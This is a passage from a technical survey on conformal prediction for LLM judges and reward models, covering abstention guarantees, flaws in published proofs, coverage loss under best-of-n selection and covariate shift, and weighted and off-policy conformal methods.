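People also agree more on the accepted pairs. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new judgments for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on accepted pairs and 82% on the others. If raters chose at random, an average of 75% would side with the majority in groups of three and 69% in groups of five, so 82% is closer to chance than it looks. Training only on accepted judgments therefore means using a sample tilted toward easy comparisons.

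*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the idea by sending uncertain cases to a second evaluation mode before abstaining. It reports more accepted cases than abstention with a single mode, and observed error rates at or below the target in every configuration tested.

### A bound on average, and a gap in its proof

The binomial bound is cautious, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, try to accept more judgments by controlling only the average over calibration sets. Their uncertainty score starts from two queries to the judge, with the responses in opposite orders. The score is the entropy of the average probability p that the judge assigns to response A:

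−[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 in both orders, the score is 0.20. If it gives A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second, the average is 0.65 and the score is also 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69. Computing the score requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

The calibration rule, which comes from *LEC* (2025), accepts as many cases as possible subject to

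errors among accepted calibration pairs ≤ α × (number accepted) − 1.

With α = 0.1 and 100 accepted pairs, this allows nine errors, while the binomial bound allows five. The stated guarantee is that the probability of accepting a wrong judgment is at most α times the probability of accepting any judgment. Both probabilities are averages over calibration sets and new pairs.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration, and averaged over 1,000 random splits. These are the results for the smallest and largest judges at α = 0.1:

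| Benchmark | Judge | Error rate without abstention | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

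The system accepts fewer judgments under stricter targets. At α = 0.05 on MT-Bench, it accepted only 1.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's judgments and 7.2% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Because the average error rate is just below the target, a substantial share of individual calibration sets, perhaps close to half, must give an error rate above it.

The theorem behind these results is false as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty score is pure noise. Any group of accepted judgments then has an error rate of 20%, so accepting any group violates a limit of α = 0.1. But the ten calibration pairs with the lowest scores are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and ten correct pairs are enough to satisfy the rule. The system then accepts judgments at twice the permitted error rate. The binomial method can make the same error, but with probability at most δ, which its guarantee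 allows.

The proof wrongly treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs at the chosen threshold. The threshold depends only on the calibration pairs, and the rule selected it because they happened to contain few errors. Standard conformal risk control, from which this rule derives, avoids this problem because a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. Here, accepting one more case can raise or lower the loss.

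Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that how far the error rate can exceed its target depends on how stable the threshold is. For a similar rule without the "− 1", let K be the most places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one example is deleted. With 1,000 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, the excess is at most about 0.0018 times the average of K, divided by the share of cases accepted. If K averages 10 and the system accepts half of the cases, the limit is 3.6 percentage points. A score that separates right from wrong judgments well should keep K small, which probably explains why the measured error rates are so close to the target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a bound on the excess loss that doesn't depend on stability and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the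 square root of the number of labels.

The experiments also left out ties, as do most tests of pairwise judges. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that people called about 40% of comparisons ties in its Chatbot Arena data. A deployed system can't know in advance which pairs a rater would call a tie, so a guarantee calibrated only on pairs without ties does not apply to all the pairs the system judges.

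### Choosing among more than two responses

Best-of-n sampling requires choosing among many responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles 5, 10 or 20 candidates in two stages, using confidence scores computed from simulated annotators.

1. For each calibration prompt, find the rank that the judge gives to the response that humans prefer. The conformal quantile of these ranks is k, and the shortlist for a new prompt consists of the judge's top k candidates. It contains the human favorite with probability at least 1 − α.
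2. Within the shortlist, measure the margin between the judge's pick and the runner-up. Accept the pick if the margin exceeds a threshold, calibrated with the same binomial procedure as in *Trust or Escalate*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε among accepted cases *whose shortlist contains the human favorite*.

Combining the stages gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) that an accepted pick is right, or 81% when both rates are 10%. This step also assumes that the shortlist does not omit the favorite more often in accepted cases than in general. Li and colleagues support this assumption with experiments, but exchangeability does not imply it. Without it, the 10% of shortlists that omit the favorite could all be among the accepted cases. If the system accepts 64% of cases, the omission rate among them could reach 16%, and the guarantee would fall to about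 76%.

The tests used four datasets, each with about 3,000 prompts for each number of candidates. With ten candidates, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favorite 54% to 60% of the time without abstention. The two-stage method accepted 64% to 72% of its picks, and 88% to 90% of those were right. It met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of random splits. For Llama-3-8B, it accepted 40% to 49% of picks.

Li and colleagues report that single-stage thresholding met the target in only 48% to 79% of splits. They attribute this to confidence no longer rising with agreement when there are many candidates. That explanation is doubtful, since the binomial procedure is valid without that relationship. The single-stage baseline figures are also inconsistent. With Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, one version averaged 74% agreement with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet reportedly reached 81% in 47.6% of splits.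 With that mean and standard deviation, no distribution can reach 81% in more than about 13% of splits, even allowing for rounding. The two-stage results may well be sound, but this baseline is poor evidence that two stages are necessary.

### Position bias and intransitive preferences

Many judges favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This does not invalidate a selective guarantee, because calibration treats the judge and its confidence score as a fixed function and counts the errors. If the order is randomized, a judge that always picks the first response would be wrong about half the time, and a valid procedure would rarely accept its judgments. Position bias therefore reduces the number of accepted judgments. Querying the judge in both orders recovers some of them. In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, this raised the probability that a correct judgment gets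 higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.70 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench.

A developer has to assign the order of the two responses in the same way during calibration and use. If the developer randomizes it for calibration but later always puts the new model's response second, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

Preferences are intransitive when a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Gupta and Kumar had four judges compare every pair among eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but a third to a half of documents had at least one. For fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds for one judge. A bound on errors in single comparisons still holds when there are cycles, because it never combines comparisons. But accepted judgments can still form a cycle, and if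 each has an error rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of three is wrong can be as high as 30%. Pairs that share a prompt or a response are also dependent, so a calibration set with many pairs per prompt contains less information than the same number of independent pairs. The developer can use one pair per prompt, or treat a larger unit as exchangeable.

### Whole models as the exchangeable unit

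Kargi and Salinas treat an entire language model as the unit, which is the largest natural choice. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit a Bradley–Terry strength to each model from human votes and report it on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. They aim to predict a new model's human Elo rating using only comparisons by a language-model judge.

Each of the 55 models has two ratings, one computed from the judge's comparisons and one from human votes. The nonconformity score is the absolute difference between the two ratings, divided by a bootstrap estimate of the sampling error in the judge's rating. Of the 55 models, 27 were used for calibration and the other 28 for testing.

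Each judge compared about 25,000 pairs of responses, but the conformal sample size is 27, the number of models. The rank is ⌈28 × 0.9⌉ = 26, so the second-largest error sets the interval width. Expected coverage is 26/28, or 93%. If the models are independent draws, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of almost 5 points. Models from the same family probably make similar errors, which would increase the standard deviation.

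Median interval widths ranged from 132 to 261 points across eight judges when each comparison counted simply as a win, loss or tie. Counting a narrow win the same as a decisive one exaggerated the differences between models, so strong models came out too high and weak ones too low. Replacing each result with a win probability, fitted to human votes on other models, cut the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points and the widths to between 74 and 143. Average coverage was 92% to 96%. (A lead of 75 points corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons.)

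Errors that depend on a model's strength don't break exchangeability as long as new models come from the same mix as the calibration models, but new models tend to be stronger. When Kargi and Salinas calibrated on models released before a cutoff date and tested on later ones, the nominal 90% intervals covered 93.0% of human ratings with win probabilities but only 77.8% with wins, losses and ties. Even with win probabilities, intervals calibrated on the original data covered only 71.2% of ratings on a newer Chatbot Arena collection and 82.4% on a French one. Recalibrating the width on models from the new collection restored coverage to about 94% on both, but this requires human ratings for those models.

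## How policy optimization and new domains break exchangeability

Kargi and Salinas's intervals lost coverage on newer chatbots and on other collections of votes. The coverage proof doesn't apply there, because the new cases aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases. Optimizing a policy against the reward model causes the same problem, and it can be much worse, because the optimizer selects responses using the same scores whose errors the interval has to cover.

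### What can change between calibration and use

For a reward model that predicts human ratings, the input x is a prompt and a response, and the label y is the rating. Each calibration example consists of an input drawn from a distribution P(x) and a rating drawn from P(y | x).

Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes from P(x) to Q(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a developer collects calibration ratings for the reference policy's responses and then deploys an optimized policy that writes longer answers. Raters would still judge any given answer the same way, but long answers are now more common. A new domain can also cause covariate shift by changing the prompts, for instance when a reward model calibrated on casual questions scores answers to legal ones.

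*A change in how raters judge the same response* alters P(y | x), even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose new guidelines tell raters to mark down flattery, and ratings of flattering responses fall by half a point. If the errors behind the earlier ±0.8 interval were normally distributed around zero, coverage on these responses drops from 90% to about 73%. A developer can detect covariate shift by comparing old and new text, but detecting this change requires new ratings, which the developer can get by asking current raters to re-rate some old calibration responses.

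Under *feedback covariate shift*, P(y | x) stays fixed, but the new input distribution depends on the earlier data. Suppose a developer trains ten policies and uses the calibration ratings to decide which one to deploy. A different calibration set might have led to a different policy, so the new response is no longer independent of the calibration errors. This case needs its own methods, and Barber and Tibshirani (2025) note in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* that earlier work studied it in experimental design.

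Optimizing against a reward model produces ordinary covariate shift, without this feedback, if the developer fits the model on ratings outside the calibration set, freezes it, and keeps the calibration set out of every later decision. The optimized policy may then depend on any flaw in the reward model, but not on which examples were in the calibration set.

Covariate shift can lower coverage, raise it, or leave it unchanged. Let c(x) be the probability that the interval covers the rating of input x. Coverage is the average of c(x) over the input distribution, which is P before the shift and Q after it. If c(x) is the same for all inputs, covariate shift does not change coverage. If the new inputs are easier to cover, coverage rises.

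### A best-of-n example

Suppose a developer calibrates 95% intervals on the reference policy's responses. For each prompt, the human rating falls outside the interval for half of the responses in the top tenth of reward scores and inside it for all the others. Overall coverage is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, so a test on randomly held-out responses would not reveal a problem.

The developer then switches to best-of-n sampling with n = 16.

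1. One sampled response falls outside the top tenth with probability 0.9.
2. All 16 fall outside it with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19.
3. In every other case at least one response is in the top tenth, so the highest-scoring one is too. This has probability 0.81.
4. Coverage is therefore 1 − 0.81 × 0.5, or about 59%.

The error rate has risen from 5% to 41%, although the reward model, the interval and the raters are unchanged. The table gives the error rate for other values of n, along with the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two scores are tied.

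| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chosen response in the top tenth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% | 83% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 57% | 72% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% | 59% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99.9% | 50% |

Training a policy can have the same effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) gives the standard solution to the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor exponential in its reward, then rescales. If the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats puts about 82% of its responses in the top tenth of that range. Coverage would again be about 59%. Actual training may not reach this optimum, and it can also change the responses in ways the score does not capture.

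The developer could compute a separate interval for the top tenth of scores. At 95% coverage, this requires at least 19 labels in that group, or about 190 labels if the developer rates responses at random. The separate interval would be enough here if the misses are spread evenly within the top tenth. But with a larger n, the chosen response tends to have a higher score. With n = 64, it comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, and getting 19 labels in that group requires rating about 1,900 random responses.

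*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the density of the best of n responses as n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. This density is also the likelihood ratio, so a developer can use it to reweight the calibration examples.

### Why optimization finds the errors

The example assumed that the misses were in the top tenth. Khalaf and colleagues use the *winner's curse* in auctions to explain why misses can generally be expected there. The highest bidder for an item has probably overestimated its value. Similarly, a response usually gets the highest of 16 scores partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

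Suppose a reward model is equally accurate on all kinds of responses. For every prompt, human ratings of the responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the rating plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. A 90% interval calibrated on random responses has a half-width of 1.64. If the highest-scoring of 16 responses is chosen, its score is on average 2.5 above the mean. Half of that is error, so the reward model overrates the chosen response by 1.25 on average, and the interval covers its human rating only about 69% of the time.

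In this example, the chosen response's true quality is 1.25 points above average. Coverage can therefore fall well before *reward hacking* begins, which is when further optimization lowers true quality.

The developer can easily fix this failure by first halving each score's distance from the mean, so that the prediction equals the average rating of responses with that score. The remaining error no longer depends on the score, so 90% intervals keep their coverage for every n and are narrower (±1.16). Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so coverage at every score level is enough to preserve coverage after selection. That coverage is hard to check at the highest scores, where a random calibration set contains few examples.

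At the highest scores, true quality depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyze this assuming that true rewards are bounded and errors are independent of them. With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score still indicates a good response, and true quality keeps rising with n. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, quality levels off. With Student-t errors, whose tails are heavier still, an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a good response, and quality eventually returns to the average of a random draw.

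If a reward model's errors are largest for bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

The decline can also begin beyond the range anyone has tested. In simulations with Student-t errors (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

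### A bound on the lost coverage

How bad can it get? One general answer uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. Coverage is an event. If only the distribution of the new case changes, by a distance d, the probability of coverage can fall by at most d:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

Best-of-16 and random sampling differ most in how often a response scores above the 83rd percentile, where the density 16·u¹⁵ exceeds 1. A random response scores that high with probability 0.17 and the best of 16 with probability 0.95, so d is about 0.78. The guaranteed coverage of a 95% interval therefore falls to 17% of ratings. Even at n = 2, where d is 0.25, it falls to 70%.

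Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that holds even when the examples depend on each other. Let Z be the sequence of m calibration examples followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zᵐ)] / (m + 1).

If a swap is almost undetectable, the new error is almost equally likely to have been in either position, and the rank argument nearly holds. Here the swap is easy to detect, because the best of 16 responses beats one further random response with probability 16/17, a probability that falls to 1/17 after the swap. The distance is 15/17, or 0.88, which lowers the guarantee to about 7%. The simpler argument is therefore better when only the new input's distribution changes.

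Both bounds are loose here because neither accounts for how rare misses were before the shift. An interval that misses 5% of the reference policy's ratings does worst under best-of-16 if all of its misses are in the top 5% of scores. It then covers the rating only when all 16 responses score below that group, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. So coverage under best-of-16 can't fall below 44% for any 95% interval, as long as the calibration data weren't used in the choice.

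The same calculation gives a crude remedy. To keep 95% coverage after best-of-16 no matter which responses the intervals miss, the developer can calibrate for 99.7% coverage on the reference policy, which takes at least 312 labels. With exactly 312, the half-width is the largest error in the calibration set, so the intervals may be too wide to be useful.

Barber and colleagues also show that it is enough to compare the distributions of errors rather than those of whole prompts and responses. This can help a lot if the shift mostly affects features unrelated to the errors. In the best-of-16 example, the distance between error distributions is 0.36 if the errors covered by the interval have the same distribution at every score, and the simple bound then equals the exact coverage of 59%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation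 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller. But estimating either distance between errors requires ratings of the new policy's responses, and a developer who has those ratings could use them to recalibrate instead.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Conditional coverage would solve the problem of covariate shift completely. If c(x) is at least 1 − α for every prompt and response, so is its average over any new distribution of inputs, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. The reverse also holds: a method that keeps its coverage under every covariate shift must have conditional coverage, since a shift could concentrate on any group of inputs where coverage was low. (Feedback covariate shift is harder still. c(x) is an average over calibration sets, and the feedback could favor inputs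 on which this particular calibration set gives a poor interval.)

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all data distributions. Suppose that no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements. Any method with guaranteed conditional coverage must then include every possible label, at essentially every input, with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

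1. Choose any input x and any label y, however implausible. Alter the data distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, a draw is exactly (x, y).
2. Under the altered distribution, x has positive probability and its label is always y. The method guarantees coverage at x for every distribution, so its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. A sample of m labeled examples from the altered distribution includes the added point with probability at most mε. Otherwise it is just like a sample from the original distribution. Under the original distribution, the set must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − mε.
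4. ε can be as small as we like, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

For unbounded numerical labels, the interval has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. For whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 and α = 0.1, the set must contain on average at least 4.5 of the five ratings. For a comparison without ties, the set must contain both outcomes at least 80% of the time. The trivial procedure described earlier, which ignores the data, does just as well. The theorem also applies to well-behaved distributions, so a method can't give narrow intervals even on easy data.

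Text doesn't strictly meet the theorem's condition, because prompts and responses are finite strings and each can have positive probability, but this is little help when the text is free-form. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conditional coverage is possible when inputs repeat, because the developer can calibrate separately on the examples with exactly that input. At 90% coverage, this requires at least nine ratings of the same response to the same prompt. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw and there are 1,000 calibration examples, changing only that response's label in the proof above shows that each possible label must still be in the prediction set with probability at least 89.9%.

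A weaker goal is coverage of at least 1 − α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A simple way to achieve this is to use intervals with marginal coverage 1 − αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one subgroup of size δ, its error rate is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every subgroup containing at least a tenth of the inputs, this method uses 99.5% intervals. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved that no method that works for all distributions and all such subgroups can do essentially better on average interval length.

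A developer must therefore restrict either the distributions or the shifts. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a partial way around the impossibility result, which is to require that the coverage error average to zero after weighting by chosen functions of the input. If one of these functions is the likelihood ratio of a particular shift, this requirement means that coverage is correct under that shift. But to choose the functions, the developer needs some idea of which shifts to expect.

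### Measured failures

Direct tests of reward intervals under optimization would best show how much coverage is lost in practice. The study by Gui and colleagues comes close, but it measures whether the chosen responses are correct, not whether an interval covers a rating. It used PPE, a public benchmark for reward models, with 32 responses per prompt in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For 13 reward models on five tasks, it compared the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average correctness of all responses.

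In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring responses were at least as good as average. The six failures were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, choosing by reward reduced correctness from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Using half of the labeled data to set a limit on n raised correctness on the other half by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, compared with always using n = 32.

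Severe failures at the top of the score range therefore seem to be uncommon in current reward models, at least up to n = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the measurement of the top scores at predicting where a limit on n would help, so standard tests could detect these failures. But the 59 other combinations provide little evidence about interval coverage. In the normal example above, coverage fell from 90% to 69% even though the chosen responses were much better than average.

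*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage directly under a change of domain, but for factual claims rather than rewards. Its method removes doubtful claims from a language model's answer, and the conformal guarantee applies to the probability that every remaining claim is true. The method calibrates separately for answers with low, medium and high estimated risk of false claims.

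To create a shift, Noh and colleagues ranked answers to medical questions by an automatic factuality score. They assigned more of the easy ones to calibration and more of the hard ones to testing, and kept the annotation procedure the same. These are the success rates with and without the shift:

| Risk group | 80% target, no shift | 80% target, easy to hard | 90% target, no shift | 90% target, easy to hard |
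|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Medium | 79% | 65% | 91% | 82% |
| High | 80% | 77% | 89% | 88% |

At the 80% target, the error rate in the medium-risk group rose from 21% to 35%, even though each group was calibrated separately. Separate calibration protects against a change in the proportions of the groups, but here the answers within each group also became harder. A developer who calibrates a reward model separately for coding, medical and casual prompts would have the same problem if the coding prompts became harder.

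## Reweighting calibration data when the likelihood ratio is known

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction, which can correct for covariate shift, including shifts within a group of prompts, if the developer knows the likelihood ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) for each calibration input. Here P is the input distribution during calibration and Q is the new one, so w(x) measures how much more likely an input has become. The method weights each calibration error by its ratio, so errors on inputs that have become more common count for more.

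### The weighted recipe

The developer fits the reward model and computes the m calibration errors exactly as in split conformal prediction. Only the choice of the half-width q changes, and it now depends on the new input x:

1. Compute the likelihood ratio of every calibration input and of the new input. Let S be the sum of all m + 1 ratios.
2. Give the error on calibration input xᵢ the probability w(xᵢ)/S. Put the remaining probability, w(x)/S, at infinity, as a stand-in for the unknown error on the new case.
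3. Let q be the smallest value such that the errors up to q have a total probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose that α = 0.1, the calibration ratios add up to 190 and the new response has a ratio of 10. Then S = 200, and 5% of the probability is at infinity. The calibration errors up to q must have a total weight of at least 180 out of 190, so q is roughly the 95th percentile of the weighted errors rather than the 90th. If all ratios equal 1, the recipe gives the same rank as before, ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the "+ 1" accounts for the point mass at infinity.

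If the new response had a ratio of 25 instead, the point at infinity would have 25/215, or 11.6%, of the probability. No finite q could then reach 90%, so the method would return the whole rating scale, because the calibration set has too little evidence about responses of this kind.

The developer needs the ratios only up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 2. A factor that differs from prompt to prompt does not cancel. The method also requires every input that can occur under Q to be possible under P. If the new policy can produce responses that the reference policy cannot, the calibration data has no labels for them, and reweighting the existing labels cannot make up for that.

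### Why the weighted interval covers the label

The ordinary proof relied on the new error being equally likely to have any rank. Under covariate shift, the ranks are not equally likely, but we can compute their probabilities from the likelihood ratios. Suppose we see all m + 1 labeled examples, including the new one, in a shuffled list.

1. If example i is the new one, the probability density of the data is the product of every example's density under the calibration distribution, times w(xᵢ). The extra factor is there because the new input came from Q instead of P. The labels add no factor of their own, since P(y | x) is the same in both cases. *This is where the proof uses covariate shift.*
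2. The product is the same whichever example is the new one. Given the list, example i is therefore the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/S.
3. The new error is thus a random draw from the m + 1 errors with these probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α, it is no larger than the (1 − α) quantile of this weighted distribution.
4. The recipe doesn't know the new error and puts infinity in its place. This can only raise the quantile, so coverage is still at least 1 − α.

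Tibshirani and colleagues call data *weighted exchangeable* if the joint density factors into one weight function per example and a term that does not depend on the order of the examples. Independent draws from different distributions satisfy this condition, as do some dependent draws.

The weighted method can overshoot its target coverage by much more than the ordinary one, because a single heavily weighted example can raise the cumulative probability from 85% to 97%, and the interval then has to include that example.

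### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method, with a target of 90% coverage, on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, each with five features. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter (about 375 points) and kept the rest for testing. They created a shift by resampling the test points with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two features, so they knew the true likelihood ratio.

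| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True ratios | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated ratios | 91.0% |

The last row holds for both logistic regression and random forests as ways to estimate the ratios. (Five features are a far easier case than text.)

Average coverage recovered, but it varied more from trial to trial than without a shift. The reason is that a few heavily weighted examples largely determine q. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

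(w₁ + … + w_m)² / (w₁² + … + w_m²).

The effective sample size equals m if all weights are the same and 1 if a single example has all the weight. The formula is a heuristic, but it worked well when Tibshirani and colleagues tested it. They ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only that many calibration points, and coverage varied almost exactly as much as with the weighted method.

The weighted intervals were still longer than those from the ordinary method at the same effective sample size. The regression was fit to the old distribution and predicted less well on the new one. Reweighting the calibration set does not change the model's predictions, so the intervals must be longer to cover its larger errors.

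### Exact weights for best-of-n

For most shifts the developer has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is hard for text. Best-of-n sampling is an exception because the ratio is exactly n·u^(n−1), the density from Gui and colleagues, where u is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score below the given response. This holds for any language model and any reward model, as long as scores are not tied and the prompt distribution does not change. To find u for a calibration response, the developer can sample and score more responses to its prompt, which takes computation but no human labels.

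In the earlier best-of-16 example, the misses were 5% of the calibration examples but have about 41% of the weight. The weighted method therefore widens the interval until the errors outside it and the mass at infinity together make up at most 5% of the total weight.

How many labels does this take? The two answers below are calculations from the density, not results of a published experiment.

The first concerns the effective sample size. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

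∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1).

As the number of labels m grows, the effective sample size divided by m approaches the squared average weight over the average squared weight, which is (2n − 1)/n². At n = 16 this ratio is 31/256, or about 12%, so 1,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 121. For large n the ratio is close to 2/n.

The second is the number of labels needed for a finite interval on every case. The interval is finite only if the mass at infinity is at most α, so the calibration weights must add up to at least w(x)(1 − α)/α, or 9w(x) at α = 0.1. The largest possible weight is n, for a response that outscores everything the reference policy would write. The calibration weights average 1, so they sum to about m, and the condition becomes roughly **m ≥ 9n**.

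| n | Effective share of labels | Labels worth 99 unweighted ones | Labels for finite intervals on every case (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99 | 9 |
| 2 | 75% | 132 | 18 |
| 4 | 44% | 226 | 36 |
| 8 | 23% | 422 | 72 |
| 16 | 12% | 818 | 144 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 3,193 | 576 |

The label counts in the last column are optimistic because the sum of the weights varies. With 144 labels at n = 16, the sum falls below 144 about half the time, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of finite intervals needs roughly 200 labels.

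With fewer labels the guarantee still holds, but partly because some intervals cover the whole scale, which makes them useless. Suppose n = 16 and there are 99 labels whose weights add up to 99. Any response with a weight above 11 then gets the whole scale as its interval. These responses score above about the 97.5th percentile of the reference policy's scores, and best-of-16 returns one of them a third of the time.

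### Predicting the rating before the response exists

So far the reward model has scored an existing response. A developer might instead want to predict the rating of the new policy's response to a prompt before generating it. Statisticians call this problem *off-policy prediction*: using data from an old policy to predict the reward under a new one. They study it in contextual bandits, where each round has one context (the prompt), one action (the response) and one reward (the rating).

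Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, point out that this is not covariate shift. The input is now the prompt alone, and its distribution stays the same. What changes is the distribution of ratings for a given prompt, because the new policy writes different responses. Their weight is the ratio of these two distributions,

w(x, y) = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x),

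where y is the rating and each probability is an average over the responses that the policy might write. The weight depends on the unknown rating, so the method has to try each candidate rating in turn and keep those whose nonconformity score is below their own cutoff. Taufiq and colleagues used a grid of 100 candidates.

In the off-policy version, which predicts a rating before the response is generated, the weight is harder to compute because it requires a model of how ratings are distributed for each prompt and response. For a response that already exists, the ratio is π_new(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt), which contains no ratings, so a developer who can run both language models can compute it. The off-policy interval applies to whatever response the new policy might write, good or bad, so it will usually be wider. For a language model, generating the response first normally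 takes little compute and makes the problem easier. The off-policy version makes more sense in medicine, where the aim is to avoid trying the action on a patient.

In simulations with four actions and 5,000 calibration points, Taufiq and colleagues compared ordinary conformal prediction with their method, at a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, largest shift | Width, no shift | Width, largest shift |
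|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 90% | 85% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Weighted, true ratios | 90% | 90% | 8.91 | 9.59 |
| Weighted, estimated ratios | 90% | 91% | 9.08 | 9.97 |
| Quantiles of the fitted outcome model | 90% | 87% | 8.78 | 8.33 |

The last row uses the same fitted outcome model as the estimated ratios, but without conformal calibration. The model's errors mattered less when they affected only the weights.

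On a dataset of website recommendations, the shift had the opposite effect. Ordinary coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the new policy moved away from the old one, while weighted coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. Ignoring a shift can therefore also make the prediction sets needlessly large.

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid the outcome model by selecting examples. For each logged example, they draw an action with probability proportional to the new policy's probability divided by the old one's, and keep the example if the drawn action matches the logged one. Suppose the old policy chose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the new policy chooses each 50% of the time. The draw then has a 20% chance of picking A and an 80% chance of picking B, so the selected examples split evenly. Drawing from the new policy itself would not work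 in general. In this example, it would keep half of the examples of each action, so 80% of the selected examples would still be A. The chance of selection can vary with the context, so the selected contexts can still have a covariate shift, which ordinary weights can correct. On data from a short-video platform, four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes at a 90% target.

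### Long sequences

Zhang and colleagues' method needs an exact match at every decision in a sequence, so the number of usable examples shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. Weighting has a similar problem. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so its variance grows quickly with length. Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*.

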